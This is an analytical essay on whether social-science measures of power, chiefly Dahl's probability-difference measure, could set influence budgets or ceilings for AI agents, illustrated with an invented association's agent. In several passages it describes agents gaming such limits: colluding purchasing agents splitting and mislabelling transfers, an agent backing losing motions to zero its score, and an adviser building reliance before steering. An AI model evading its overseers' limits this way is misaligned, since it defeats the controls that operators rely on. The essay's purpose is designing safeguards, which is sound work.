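# Measures of power and influence from social science as limits on AI agents

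## What a budget for influence would have to do

Social scientists measure power and influence in several ways. Political scientists estimate how much one actor changes the chance that another will do something. Game theorists count how often a voter's support decides the result. Network researchers score people by their position among their contacts, or model how an idea spreads from person to person. These methods all predate today's AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by taking their own actions, such as writing to people, buying things or running code. If one of these measures could quantify the influence in each action, an operator could give an agent a fixed allowance of influence, subtract the amount each action used, and stop the agent when the allowance ran out.

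### Why limit influence

Much of the research on AI safety tries to give a system goals that stay safe however capable the system becomes. A limit on the system's effects is a safeguard in case that fails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal could end in catastrophe, because even an agent with an innocent goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. An added safety goal would probably conflict with the main goal, and the agent would look for loopholes in it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) sought a general definition of "low impact" under which a powerful AI would leave most of the world alone even if its goal were simple or dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the attempts in *Low-impact agency* and still called a formal definition elusive. A budget for influence is less ambitious,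 since it would count only an agent's effects on what others do and decide.

Operators can already cap an agent's money and computing power, but persuasion takes little of either. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue about policy with survey participants, and put the computing cost at about five cents per conversation. They estimated that winning over one voter this way would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. Nearly all of the chatbot cost goes to getting people to talk to it, so an agent that already has a mailing list avoids most of the expense.

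Those chatbots did no better than a campaign video, but newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers. The share of people who gave real money to charity was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of paid participants who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points.

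Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion outside studies and found no evidence of it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view whenever the subject came up moved opinion by one percentage point in eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. It seems that a conversation can change people's opinions a lot, but they first have to agree to have it. An agent with a job inside an organisation is probably better placed to get that agreement than a stranger's chatbot.

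### An association and its agent

For example, an AI agent might work on the staff of an association with 1,000 members. It writes to members about coming decisions and answers their replies. It holds proxies to vote for 100 members at the general meeting. It also passes messages among members, some of whom have no other contact with each other.

The example is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes US campaigns that use AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes persuade them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models an AI that represents members in a group decision.

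Different measures fit the agent's different activities. The political scientist Robert Dahl's measure is the natural choice for the letters, because it captures how much a letter changes the chance that a member does something. For the proxies, the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices count how often a bloc of votes turns a losing side into a winning one. When the agent passes messages, its influence depends on its position in the network, which centrality scores describe. If members repeat to one another what the agent wrote, models of spread can estimate how many people a message ends up influencing.

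### Budgets and ceilings

A budget is an allowance that actions use up. In *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a governance proposal for military agents, for example, every tool call has a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent keeps a running total. When the total reaches the limit a commander has set, the agent must pause and ask a human to authorise it again.

A ceiling limits how much of something an agent may hold at any one time, and acting does not use it up. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a ceiling for organisations that govern themselves by votes on a blockchain, under which all AI agents together may hold no more than a set fraction of the total voting weight. They add that no such organisation currently enforces one. If the fraction were one tenth, the association's agent could keep its hundred proxies but would have to refuse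 another. Voting those proxies on forty motions in a year would bring it no closer to the ceiling.

The literature uses "budget" and "ceiling" loosely. The "individual-autonomy budget" in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) bounds how far apart, in security terms, any two actions available to one agent can be. It is a ceiling, because nothing depletes it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) refers to ceilings on the measured "agency levels" that developers may build into a system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead distinguishes a budget, which the agent has to reason about, from a limit, which it does not. This distinction is a useful warning, because an agent that can reason about its budget can also plan around it.

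Which kind of limit to use depends on whether the worry is power or influence. Power is the ability to change what others do or what a group decides, and its holder may never use it. Influence is the change that an actor's conduct brings about. The agent's hundred proxies are power on the eve of the general meeting. If the agent votes them and this changes the result, it has had influence. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl openly uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but he separates the base of an actor's power, meaning the resources it could exploit, from the means by which it exploits them. He writes that the base is in a sense inert. A ceiling suits the base, such as proxies held or addresses on file, and a budget suits its use.

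*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) comes closest so far to an influence budget, in both name and form. At each time step, it measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI system's policy and those the same person would have under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a "cumulative influence budget" B, and no single distance may exceed a second limit, δ.

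Suppose one letter moves a member 0.1 away from the baseline, the member stays there, and the agent never writes again. After ten steps the total is 1.0, and 0.9 of it accumulated while the agent did nothing. The sum therefore depends on how long an effect lasts as well as how large it is. This may be what one wants, but then it is hard to say how much of the budget sending a letter uses. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far the person may be from the baseline. They leave the distance measure, the size of B and the baseline open.

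### Six tests for a measure

Governance researchers have begun to ask for such numbers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents by causal impact, from E.0 for an agent that only observes to E.5 for one with comprehensive control over a physical environment. The grade combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. The paper places "mediated" environments, where the agent affects the world only through people, between simulated and physical ones.

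| | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained impact | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate impact | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive impact | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

On this scheme, an agent with intermediate impact through people gets the same grade as one with constrained impact on physical things. The association's agent would fall somewhere from E.2 to E.4, depending on how much of the association it can reshape. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades as rough guides for deciding, before deployment, how much oversight an agent needs. But an action such as sending a letter can't be deducted from a grade, because E.4 is not twice E.2 and the grades apply to an agent in a setting, not to single actions. In a footnote, they suggest a finer score, "empowerment", which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far an agent's actions can shape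 what it later senses. Empowerment also describes a capacity, so it would work better as a ceiling than as a budget.

A measure that could support a budget would have to pass six tests.

- *Unit.* It has a zero, for actions that change nothing, and a scale on which two units are twice as much as one.
- *Foresight.* The operator can compute the charge before the agent acts. A charge that arrives after the general meeting cannot stop the vote.
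- *Attribution.* The charge falls on the agent whose conduct had the effect, and copies of one agent share one account. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an agent with more computing power can run ever-larger swarms, so an allowance for each copy would be no limit at all.
- *Additivity.* Splitting an action saves nothing: ten short letters cost together what the one long letter they replace would have cost. If the parts came cheaper the agent would gain by splitting, and if they came dearer it would gain by bundling.
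- *Coverage.* A low total means that the agent has had little influence of every kind that matters.
- *Robustness.* The measure still works when the agent knows how the operator computes it and chooses its actions accordingly.

Coverage is hard even for letters alone, because changes in members' opinions may not predict changes in their behaviour. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.05) between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. In their second experiment, arguments packed with information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures. A budget measured in opinion change would have deducted the most for some of the conversations that produced the least action. An agent that knew this could choose a strategy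 that gets signatures while using little of its budget, so the budget would fail on robustness as well as coverage.

### Money as a comparison

Money, the most familiar thing to budget, meets the tests of unit, foresight, attribution and additivity within one account. Dollars are a unit with a true zero. The price of a purchase is normally known beforehand. Every payment comes from an account with an owner, and two payments of $50 reduce the balance by as much as one of $100.

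An agent may underestimate how much of its budget a whole project will use. *BAGEN* (2026) had five frontier models estimate what they would still need to finish a task, and the estimates tended to be too optimistic. But keeping a ledger only requires knowing how much of the budget the next step will use.

The condition "within one account" is important because agents that each obey their own cap can together exceed a shared limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents working for one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure (money it could not recover) in a trading day. A price alert then gave all the agents the same reason to buy at once. With only individual caps, every order was permissible, but the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor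 of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. When a shared ledger reserved a charge for each order before it went out, no run exceeded the limit.

The same ledger illustrates additivity. With only individual caps, colluding agents got a full $1.5 million transfer through by splitting it into pieces small enough to pass. The shared ledger let through $459,000 however finely they split it, because the charge depended on the money at risk, not the number of orders.

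A budget set in money would fail to cover much of the agent's influence. Suppose the association's agent talks with each of the 1,000 members. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues report, this would cost $50. Their chatbots raised support for a policy by about five points, measured some five weeks later, which here would mean fifty more supporters. By their figures, $50 of advertising would win half a voter. Fifty is surely too high, since it assumes that every member agrees to talk and responds as paid survey participants did. If the effect were only the one point that Kalla found for stealthy persuasion, the number would be ten. The conversations would cost $50 in either case, so the operator couldn't tell from the spending whether the agent had won ten supporters or fifty. The agent's other activities, such as casting a hundred proxies or delivering one member's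 message a day late, cost next to nothing.

Adding more kinds of harm to the ledger does not obviously help. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow separate accounts for losses with no common unit, because data exposure, lost availability and damage to reputation "resist a common scalar in a way money does not". Influence over people looks at least as hard to reduce to a single number.

The evidence on robustness is mixed. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents under enforced caps on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The share of tasks they solved rose with the cap, from 63.0% to 82.4%, but telling the agents their budget helped no more than adding a sentence with no content. Knowledge of the limit may therefore not matter much when the resource is simple and something outside the agent meters it and cuts it off. But those agents had a coding problem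 to solve and no substitute for tokens. In the purchasing simulation, colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which count less against the limit, and pushed the company over its limit in 77% of runs. The remedy is to have a trusted system outside the agent classify each transfer, but this would do little about the association's agent, which could spend little, report it honestly, and still get its way by writing to the members.

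## Dahl's measure: how far an action changes the chance of a response

The association's agent might win ten supporters or fifty for the same $50, so a budget for influence has to count what members do, regardless of what the agent spends. Dahl defines power in terms of what people do: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner commands every driver to keep to the right, he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn left at a junction where most cars would otherwise go straight ahead does have power over the drivers.

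### The definition

Dahl expresses the idea as a difference between two probabilities. Write w for something A does and x for a response by B. Then

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. It measures A's power while w is an action A could take but hasn't, and A's influence once A takes it.

In one of Dahl's examples, a president wants the Senate to vote for higher taxes. The chance that it does is 0.4 if the president makes a nationwide television appeal and 0.1 if he doesn't, so M is 0.3. In another example, Dahl wants his student Jones to read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. The chance that Jones reads it is 0.01 whether Dahl says nothing or asks politely, so M for asking is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, so M for the threat is 0.98.

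The professor's power over his student Jones is 0 or 0.98, depending on what the professor does. Dahl therefore describes power in four parts. In this example, the base is the professor's right to fail Jones, and the means is his threat to use it. The scope is the set of responses the actor can affect, which for a president might include Congress passing a bill or holding hearings. The amount is M, which has a value only once the means and scope are specified. This suits a budget, which requires a number for each act.

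M runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the response is statistically independent of the act. At 1, the act always produces a response that would never otherwise happen. Below 0, the act makes the response less likely, which Dahl calls negative power. In his example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son, who would otherwise have stayed home, goes swimming. Riker (1964) points out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that negative power can still be used to influence people, because a father who knows how his son reacts can order the opposite of what he wants. A budget should therefore count the size of M and ignore its sign. Otherwise the association's agent could push twenty members towards a motion and twenty away from it, and the two amounts would cancel.

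Dahl also requires that the act come before the response and that there be some connection between the two people. The order matters because someone else may have acted earlier and be the source of the influence. In his example, a company's president announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had proposed every one of them to the president beforehand. Similarly, if the association's secretary dictates the agent's letters, the members still respond after the agent acts, but the influence started with the secretary.

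M also doesn't depend on what A intends. The sociologist Steven Lukes objected that Dahl's concept was broad enough to include accidental influence, and Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replied that to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose. The 1957 paper supports Lukes's reading, since it states outright that M is independent of intent. This is an advantage when limiting an AI agent, because nobody has to determine what the agent was trying to do before counting its influence against the limit.

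### Charging one letter

Suppose a member would vote for a higher subscription fee with probability 0.30, and with probability 0.36 after reading a letter from the agent. Sending that member the letter counts as 0.06 extra votes against the agent's annual allowance. If the agent sends it to all 1,000 members and it affects each of them equally, the total is 60, which is the expected number of extra votes. With an allowance of 100 extra votes, the agent would have 40 left for the year.

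A follow-up letter that moves the same member from 0.36 to 0.40 counts for another 0.04. The two letters together count for 0.10, the same as a single longer letter that moved the member from 0.30 to 0.40. Splitting the letter therefore doesn't lower the total, provided that the operator measures each letter from where the last one left the member. If the operator instead measured each letter against a member who had read nothing, two letters that repeat each other would count for more than the one they replace, and two that work only in combination would count for nothing. A similar problem arises when two agents write to the same member and either letter would have been enough.

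The charge also depends on which response the operator chooses to measure. Dahl's respondent can be a whole body, like the Senate in the tax example, so the operator could charge for a change in the chance that the fee motion passes. Suppose all 1,000 members vote, each decides independently, and the motion needs a majority.

| Each member's chance of voting yes | Extra votes expected | Chance that the motion passes | M for the motion |
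|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 → 0.36 | 60 | about 0 → about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.48 → 0.54 | 60 | 0.10 → 0.99 | 0.90 |

The letter has the same effect on every member in both rows, but it has no effect on the fee in the first row and practically decides it in the second. A budget measured in votes would count 60 against the agent in both cases. A budget measured in decisions would count nothing for the first letter, even though it changed sixty people's votes.

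### The professor and the police

Adding up the members' charges assumed that every vote is worth the same. Dahl doubts that such sums work in general. With a probability close to one, he can get each of ten students to come to a Friday afternoon exam when they would rather leave for New York. The New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks we can say who has more power only if we are ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. They differ in scope, number of people and change in probability, and he sees no valid way to combine these into a single scale.

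Of the three, only the change in probability is easy to compare. Suppose two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support a bill with probability 0.6 whatever Dahl does, and Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, can raise this to 0.8. Johnson then has more power than Dahl over those senators on that bill. Numbers of people are harder to compare, because inducing 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not equivalent to inducing 49 senators. In the association, a letter that changes the probability of the treasurer's response by 0.06 may matter far more than one that changes an ordinary member's by the same amount.

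Scope is the hardest to compare. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. It isn't obvious that Dahl has more power just because he can get two responses and the neighbour only one. Under the narrowest rule he considers, A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains every response in B's and at least one more. The widest rule is to treat a broad class of responses as comparable and count them.

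The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a rule much like the narrow one. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the paper's first version, one range is wider than another if it contains the other. The rule is hard to dispute where it applies, since an agent that can affect both attendance and votes has more power than one that can affect attendance equally well and nothing else. But it cannot rank an agent that affects only attendance against one that affects only contracts. Even when it can rank two agents, it doesn't give an amount of power to deduct from a budget.

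Dahl concludes that comparability has no general definition. Researchers must decide what to treat as comparable based on what they want to find out, and the decision isn't arbitrary if the result is useful. An operator could likewise decide based on what it wants to protect. But unlike the senators in Dahl's study, who weren't trying to score low, an agent that wants to save its budget has a reason to look for whichever response the operator has given too little weight.

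### Why influence has no currency

People use money to deal with the same problem every day, since apples and haircuts have no more in common than votes and contracts. In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin asks why political power has nothing similar. He calculates that in an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People avoid this by agreeing to price everything in terms of a single good. That agreement is what makes money special, since soldiers, tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs, dollars or gold. There is no such agreement in politics, and without it Baldwin thinks it would be folly to pretend that a common measure exists.

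On this account the obstacle is a missing convention, so an operator could try to create one for its own agent by fixing exchange rates between responses. Suppose the agent sends a reminder that raises each member's chance of attending the general meeting by 0.02, which adds an expected 20 attendances. It also sends the treasurer a memo that raises the chance of signing a contract by 0.5. If a signed contract counts as much as 10 attendances, the memo's influence is 5 and the reminder's is 20. If it counts as much as 100, the memo's influence is 50. The members' and the treasurer's behaviour doesn't determine which rate is right. The board that runs the agent could also set rates in its own interest, for example by making letters about its own re-election count for little.

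In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a composite index of the power that technology companies, governments, universities and civil society hold over one another in AI. For each pair of actors, the index would record the four parts of power that Dahl identified, along with costs to both sides. They compare it to the Human Development Index, which combines several aspects of a country's development into one figure.

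Kim and colleagues would recruit experts from all four groups and question them anonymously, in repeated rounds, until their answers settle. The panel would agree on the actors, dimensions and data. The organising team would then carry out the later steps, including setting the weights, with further expert advice where needed. This may be a sensible way to reach the agreement that Baldwin found missing, but a panel can agree on a weight without any fact making it correct, and a different panel might choose another. Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not be measurable on a common scale, and they would publish the separate figures and a written report alongside any overall profile.

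The index would also serve a different purpose from a budget. It describes whole groups and tracks how their positions change over time, so it gives no figure for the effect of a single letter. A disputed weight does more damage in a budget, where it determines whether the agent may act, than in a published index, where readers can look at the components.

Baldwin suspects that a general currency of power would be undesirable even if someone could create it. Under a totalitarian government, membership of the ruling party gives a person power in homes, in shops and on the street, whereas a badge or title under a constitutional government works only within narrow limits. He thinks these limits may be an important safeguard. Similarly, if the agent had a single budget in a common unit, it could leave its allowance for attendance reminders unused and then use it all on the election of the board.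 A separate budget for each scope would prevent this.

### Ranking senators

Separate accounts avoid the exchange rates, but someone still has to estimate M within each scope. Dahl tried this with James March and David Nasatir for the US Senate. They ranked the 34 senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy.

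In principle, one would compare how often the Senate passes a bill when a senator works for it, works against it, or does nothing. Suppose the chances are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. Working for a bill then has an M of 0.2, and working against one has an M of 0.4 toward defeat. Dahl adds the two to get a combined measure, M*, of 0.6. The chance when the senator does nothing cancels out, so M* is just 0.7 − 0.1.

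This is convenient because no record shows what senators did before a vote. The study assumed that each senator had worked for the position he voted for, and a recorded vote is always for or against. But the cancelled term is the baseline, which a budget needs. From an M* of 0.6 alone, the association's operator could not tell whether supporting a motion should count as 0.2 or 0.4 against the budget.

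For the published ranking, the three authors used a variant that compares senators two at a time. Ordinarily, one senator ranks above another if the Senate passes more of the bills that the first favours and the second opposes than of the bills that the second favours and the first opposes. Of the 561 possible pairs among 34 senators, the study tabulated 158 (28%) for foreign policy and 206 (37%) for tax and economic policy.

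The results support Dahl's view that a measure of power must specify its scope. Of the twelve senators in the top group on tax and economic policy, only three were also in the top group on foreign policy, and six were in the bottom group on foreign policy. A single ranking would have hidden this difference. Dahl criticizes a well-known study of a large Southern city for also failing to separate issues. Local leaders in that study chose ten names from a list of forty for an unspecified project. Their answers suggested a small ruling group at the top of a pyramid, but the question did not distinguish between taxes, schools and new industry, so the study could not show whether the same people led on all three.

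Using recorded votes creates a more serious difficulty, which Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator might take no position beforehand, guess how the majority will vote, and vote that way. If the guesses are always right, the Senate passes every bill this senator supports and defeats every bill this senator opposes. The senator's M* is then 1, the highest possible score, despite having influenced nobody. A satellite is a special case, a senator who follows a powerful colleague. If Senator Hoey always followed Senator George, and George was the most powerful man in the Senate, Hoey would rank as high as George. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this, but Hoey was one of the three senators in the top group on both subjects.

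Dahl's definition handles chameleons correctly, because following the majority is equivalent to doing nothing, so M is zero. But knowing who followed whom requires observing what people did before the vote, and Dahl doubts that many such observations exist for any institution. Macrae and Price (1959) reviewed his concept in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate* and also emphasised how hard it is to define power operationally.

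An AI agent's operator is better placed than Dahl was, because the operator can keep a timestamped record of every message the agent sends. The operator would then know whether the agent wrote before or after the members had made up their minds. An operator who relied on outcomes alone could make the chameleon error of attributing influence to an agent that merely predicts the majority.

The measure could also make the opposite error and miss influence that the agent had. Suppose the members vote on forty motions, and the agent publicly supports twenty and opposes twenty. Ten motions pass in each group, so M* is zero. Yet four of the motions that the agent supported may have passed only because of its letters. To keep its score at zero, the agent only had to back enough losing motions that it did not care about. An agent on a budget would have a reason to do this, unlike a senator in the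 1940s.

### What influence costs each side

Even a correct value of M is an incomplete measure of power. The threat to fail Jones has an M of 0.98, and so would a recommendation that made Jones equally likely to read the book. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that a measure of power should also include what A gives up to acquire or use the power, and what B would lose by refusing, which he calls the strength of A's power. Jones would lose nothing by ignoring the recommendation but would fail the course by ignoring the threat.

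According to Baldwin, Dahl welcomed the amendment and, in an appendix to *Who Governs?*, his 1961 study of New Haven, drew attention to Harsanyi's forthcoming work as a highly important addition. Riker left the costs out of his comparison of definitions because he thought they did not affect the basic theory.

For a budget, what people lose by refusing matters more than Riker's remark suggests. Suppose the agent tells 100 members that they will lose a discount unless they sign a petition. Sixty sign who otherwise would not have, and forty refuse and lose the discount. The agent is charged 60. It would be charged the same for a friendly letter that won sixty signatures, although nobody would lose anything by ignoring the letter, because M counts only the people who gave in. An operator could forbid threats or charge separately for the losses of those who refuse, but the second option requires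 another exchange rate, between signatures and discounts.

The burden an action places on the agent is less of a problem. A professor who fails students too often will have to answer for it, and a president has only so many judgeships to promise. Letters that take little effort have no such limit, but each one adds its own charge, so the sum already reflects how often the agent writes.

### The verdict on the six tests

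Dahl's measure does well on unit and additivity within one scope. It has a true zero, and Riker notes that under Dahl's definition everyone's power can be zero at once, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index always gives the players shares that sum to one. Within one scope, two extra votes count twice as much as one, and splitting one letter into several doesn't lower the total if the operator updates the baseline after each. Different scopes have no common unit, so a single limit on the agent's total influence would depend on conversion rates that someone has to invent.

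Dahl's measure attributes influence reliably if the operator uses records of what the agent did, but not if it uses outcomes. Copies of the agent can share a running total, because the influence counted for each of their letters to the same member can be added in the order they write them.

Dahl's measure is hard to apply in advance. To count a letter against the agent's limit before the agent sends it, the operator must know the probability of the response both with and without the letter. Each member either receives the letter or doesn't, so the operator can't observe both cases for the same person. Past records can mislead, because the agent may have written mostly to members who were already inclined to agree. The operator could instead run an experiment by sending the letter to a random half of the association. With 500 members in each half and a true effect of 0.06, the margin of error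 would be about 0.06 either way, so even an experiment on the whole association could barely distinguish this letter from one that does nothing. Half the members would also have received the letter before the operator could estimate its effect.

The agent's own letters can also make an estimate out of date. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. On some fraction ε of occasions the person does what the AI recommends, and on the rest they do what they would have done anyway. If the person would never otherwise follow a recommendation, M therefore equals ε for that recommendation. But ε rises with use. In the simplest version of the model, reliance never fades, and each message that builds it closes a fixed share of the gap between ε and 1.

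Suppose the share is 0.01, as in one of Oberman's numerical examples, and a member starts with no reliance on the agent. The agent sends fifty helpful messages, each recommending what the member was going to do anyway. Each has an M of zero, so none counts against the agent's limit. By then ε is about 0.4, so if the fifty-first message recommends something the member would never otherwise have done, its M is about 0.4. An operator that measured the effect of such messages only at the start would count it as zero.

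Oberman proves that checking ε at deployment gives no useful bound on the eventual loss of control unless the check accounts for how long the relationship will last. A ceiling on ε that holds throughout limits how much the person's ability to secure their own ends can fall at any point, but it does not undo what the AI has already steered them into. Wiping the AI's memory can also help. In the same numerical example, an AI rewarded for approval has no incentive to build reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but starts to at 16. This suggests pairing a ceiling on reliance with a usage budget.

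The measure covers only the responses the operator has listed. If the list consists of votes and signatures, the agent is not penalized for persuading a member not to stand for the board. Nor is it penalized when members drop a proposal because they expect the agent to object, since the agent has not acted. The limited list also makes the measure less robust, because an agent that knows what is on it can work through responses that are not.

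## Power that works without an action to charge

Adding dropped proposals to the operator's list of responses wouldn't make the association's agent pay for the ones that members drop in anticipation of its objections. The difficulty lies in the idea of a budget:

1. A budget charges an agent only for its actions.
2. Some power changes what people do without any action by its holder.
3. So an agent can have a great deal of power over the association while its budget shows nothing spent.

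The first premise follows from what a budget is, so the argument depends on the second. Four situations seem to support it: people anticipate someone's reaction, someone controls the agenda, someone shapes what others want, or someone has an ability but never uses it.

### Anticipated reactions

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", under which people adjust what they do to the reaction they expect, so that reaction may never come.

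Suppose the agent reviews every motion for the general meeting and sends the members its advice. A motion passes with probability 0.5 if the agent stays silent and 0.1 if it advises against the motion. Twelve members are each considering a motion that the agent would oppose. If they all submit their motions, the agent advises against each one, and Dahl's measure assigns it 0.4 per motion, or 4.8 in total. If they all foresee this and don't submit their motions, the agent sends no advice and the measure assigns it zero. Yet the agent's effect is larger in the second case, because no motions pass. On average, six would have passed without the agent, and about one would have passed if the agent had advised against all twelve.

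*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) takes an example from a study of Springdale, a small American town. The school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that the town held to rural values, settled its business by unanimous vote and kept non-professionals in the leading posts. So they said nothing, although nobody had made any decision about their grievances.

Writing in 1953 about how to observe political power, Herbert Simon treated Friedrich's rule as an obstacle to measurement because the response comes before the thing it responds to. Dahl's condition that the act must precede the response is then not met. People can also guess wrong. Bachrach and Baratz describe someone who grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, then learns that he misread that person or that no penalty was coming. Some of the twelve members may have given up motions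 that the agent would have supported.

Members may have learned what to expect from something the agent did. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) makes a similar point about reputations, which people build through their actions rather than acquire by luck. The operator could then charge the abandoned motions to the letters that created the agent's reputation. But to set the charge for a letter against one motion in March, the operator would have to know in March how many motions members would abandon in later years because of it. Members may also form expectations that have nothing to do with the agent's conduct, for example from a rumour or a bad experience with a different AI system.

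### Control of the agenda

In *Who Governs?*, Dahl examined New Haven's decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals, and found that the most influential people differed by issue. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method overlooks issues that never come up for decision. In their view, people also have power to the extent that they create or reinforce barriers to airing a conflict in public, even unconsciously.

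Suppose the association's agent drafts the agenda. Members send in forty suggestions a year, and the meeting has time for ten. If the agent leaves out a proposal to audit its own work, the chance that the meeting discusses an audit might fall from 0.6 to zero. Leaving the proposal out is an action, so the operator can charge the agent 0.6 for it.

But suppose the board's submission form has headings for events, training and fees, and none for complaints about staff. Members who want an audit find nowhere to ask for one and give up. The agent benefits, though it didn't design the form and has left nothing out. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the phrase "mobilization of bias" for values and rules that work this way. They distinguish this bias from a decision not to act, because the bias alone is enough to keep an issue from coming up.

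The agent might also receive the audit proposal and do nothing with it. Lukes and Haglund see no reason to exclude such failures to act from the exercise of power, and give the example of the United States declining to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. They add that this requires a baseline of expectation, under which the missing action was feasible and the actor was responsible for it. An operator can create this baseline by assigning duties. If the agent must forward every proposal within two days, then still holding one on the third day is a breach whose effect the operator can charge. This works only for duties that someone anticipated and wrote down.

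Critics asked how anyone could study a decision that never happened. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the unvoiced grievance and the bias against it are observable, even if the non-event isn't. Debnam replied in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that their approach does not help empirical work. An operator could ask members privately what they had wanted to raise and why they hadn't, but the answers would come too late to charge anything in advance.

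### The shaping of wants

Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the powerful may not need to keep a grievance off the agenda if they can keep people from having it. Suppose the agent writes the association's monthly digest and always presents higher fees as an investment in the profession. After two years, few members want lower fees, so nobody proposes a cut and the agent has nothing to oppose.

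This gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. Each digest is an action, and the operator could in principle charge it for the change it makes in what members want. But the effect can outlast the charge. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of mine owners and miners in the Appalachians. The owners first won open conflicts, which gave them control of the agenda, and in time the miners stopped resisting. Similarly, the agent might use 60 extra votes in its first year to pass a bylaw that sends every motion to it for review. The bylaw would still be in force the next year, when the agent gets a new allowance.

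Some wants change without anyone acting to change them. A member who once hoped to run the training programme may stop wanting to because the agent already does most of the work. The fox in the fable likewise decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Lukes and Haglund count this among the ways power can shape wants, but note that Jon Elster, who wrote about the fable, denies that power can be the cause.

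Lukes at first held that power always harms the interests of the people subject to it. Baldwin recounts that Lukes withdrew this claim in 2005, with seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. The change makes an operator's task easier, because people's real interests are hard to judge. For example, Lukes had discussed steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, and Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed they could have had clean air without risking their jobs. An operator can charge the budget for any change in what members want, whether or not it is good for them.

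### Ability never used

Suppose the agent can edit the membership database and could suspend any member before a vote, but it never does, and no member knows that it could. Peter Morriss understands power as ability and calls it a fallacy to equate having a power with using it. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes this kind of ability, or "power to", from "power over" other people. Lazar thinks an AI system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control.

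The database access doesn't support premise 2, because nobody's behaviour changes. It supports the conclusion directly, since the agent has power and its budget records no spending. A budget can still limit this power well if the operator checks the balance before every action. An agent with 100 votes left then can't suspend 300 opponents, provided the operator has set the right charge for suspensions. The danger is a single command that does a great deal before anyone has worked out what to charge for it.

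Bachrach and Baratz would not call unused access power, because they deny that anyone can possess power. They also define power and influence more narrowly than they are defined here. For them, power exists only when someone gives in to a threat, and influence is getting someone to change course without one. In their example, a sentry orders people to halt or be shot. A soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries isn't under the sentry's power, and neither is a saboteur who runs at the gate and dies, though the sentry has the same gun in both cases. An operator who limits what an agent holds is limiting the equivalent of the gun rather than power as they define it, which may be good enough.

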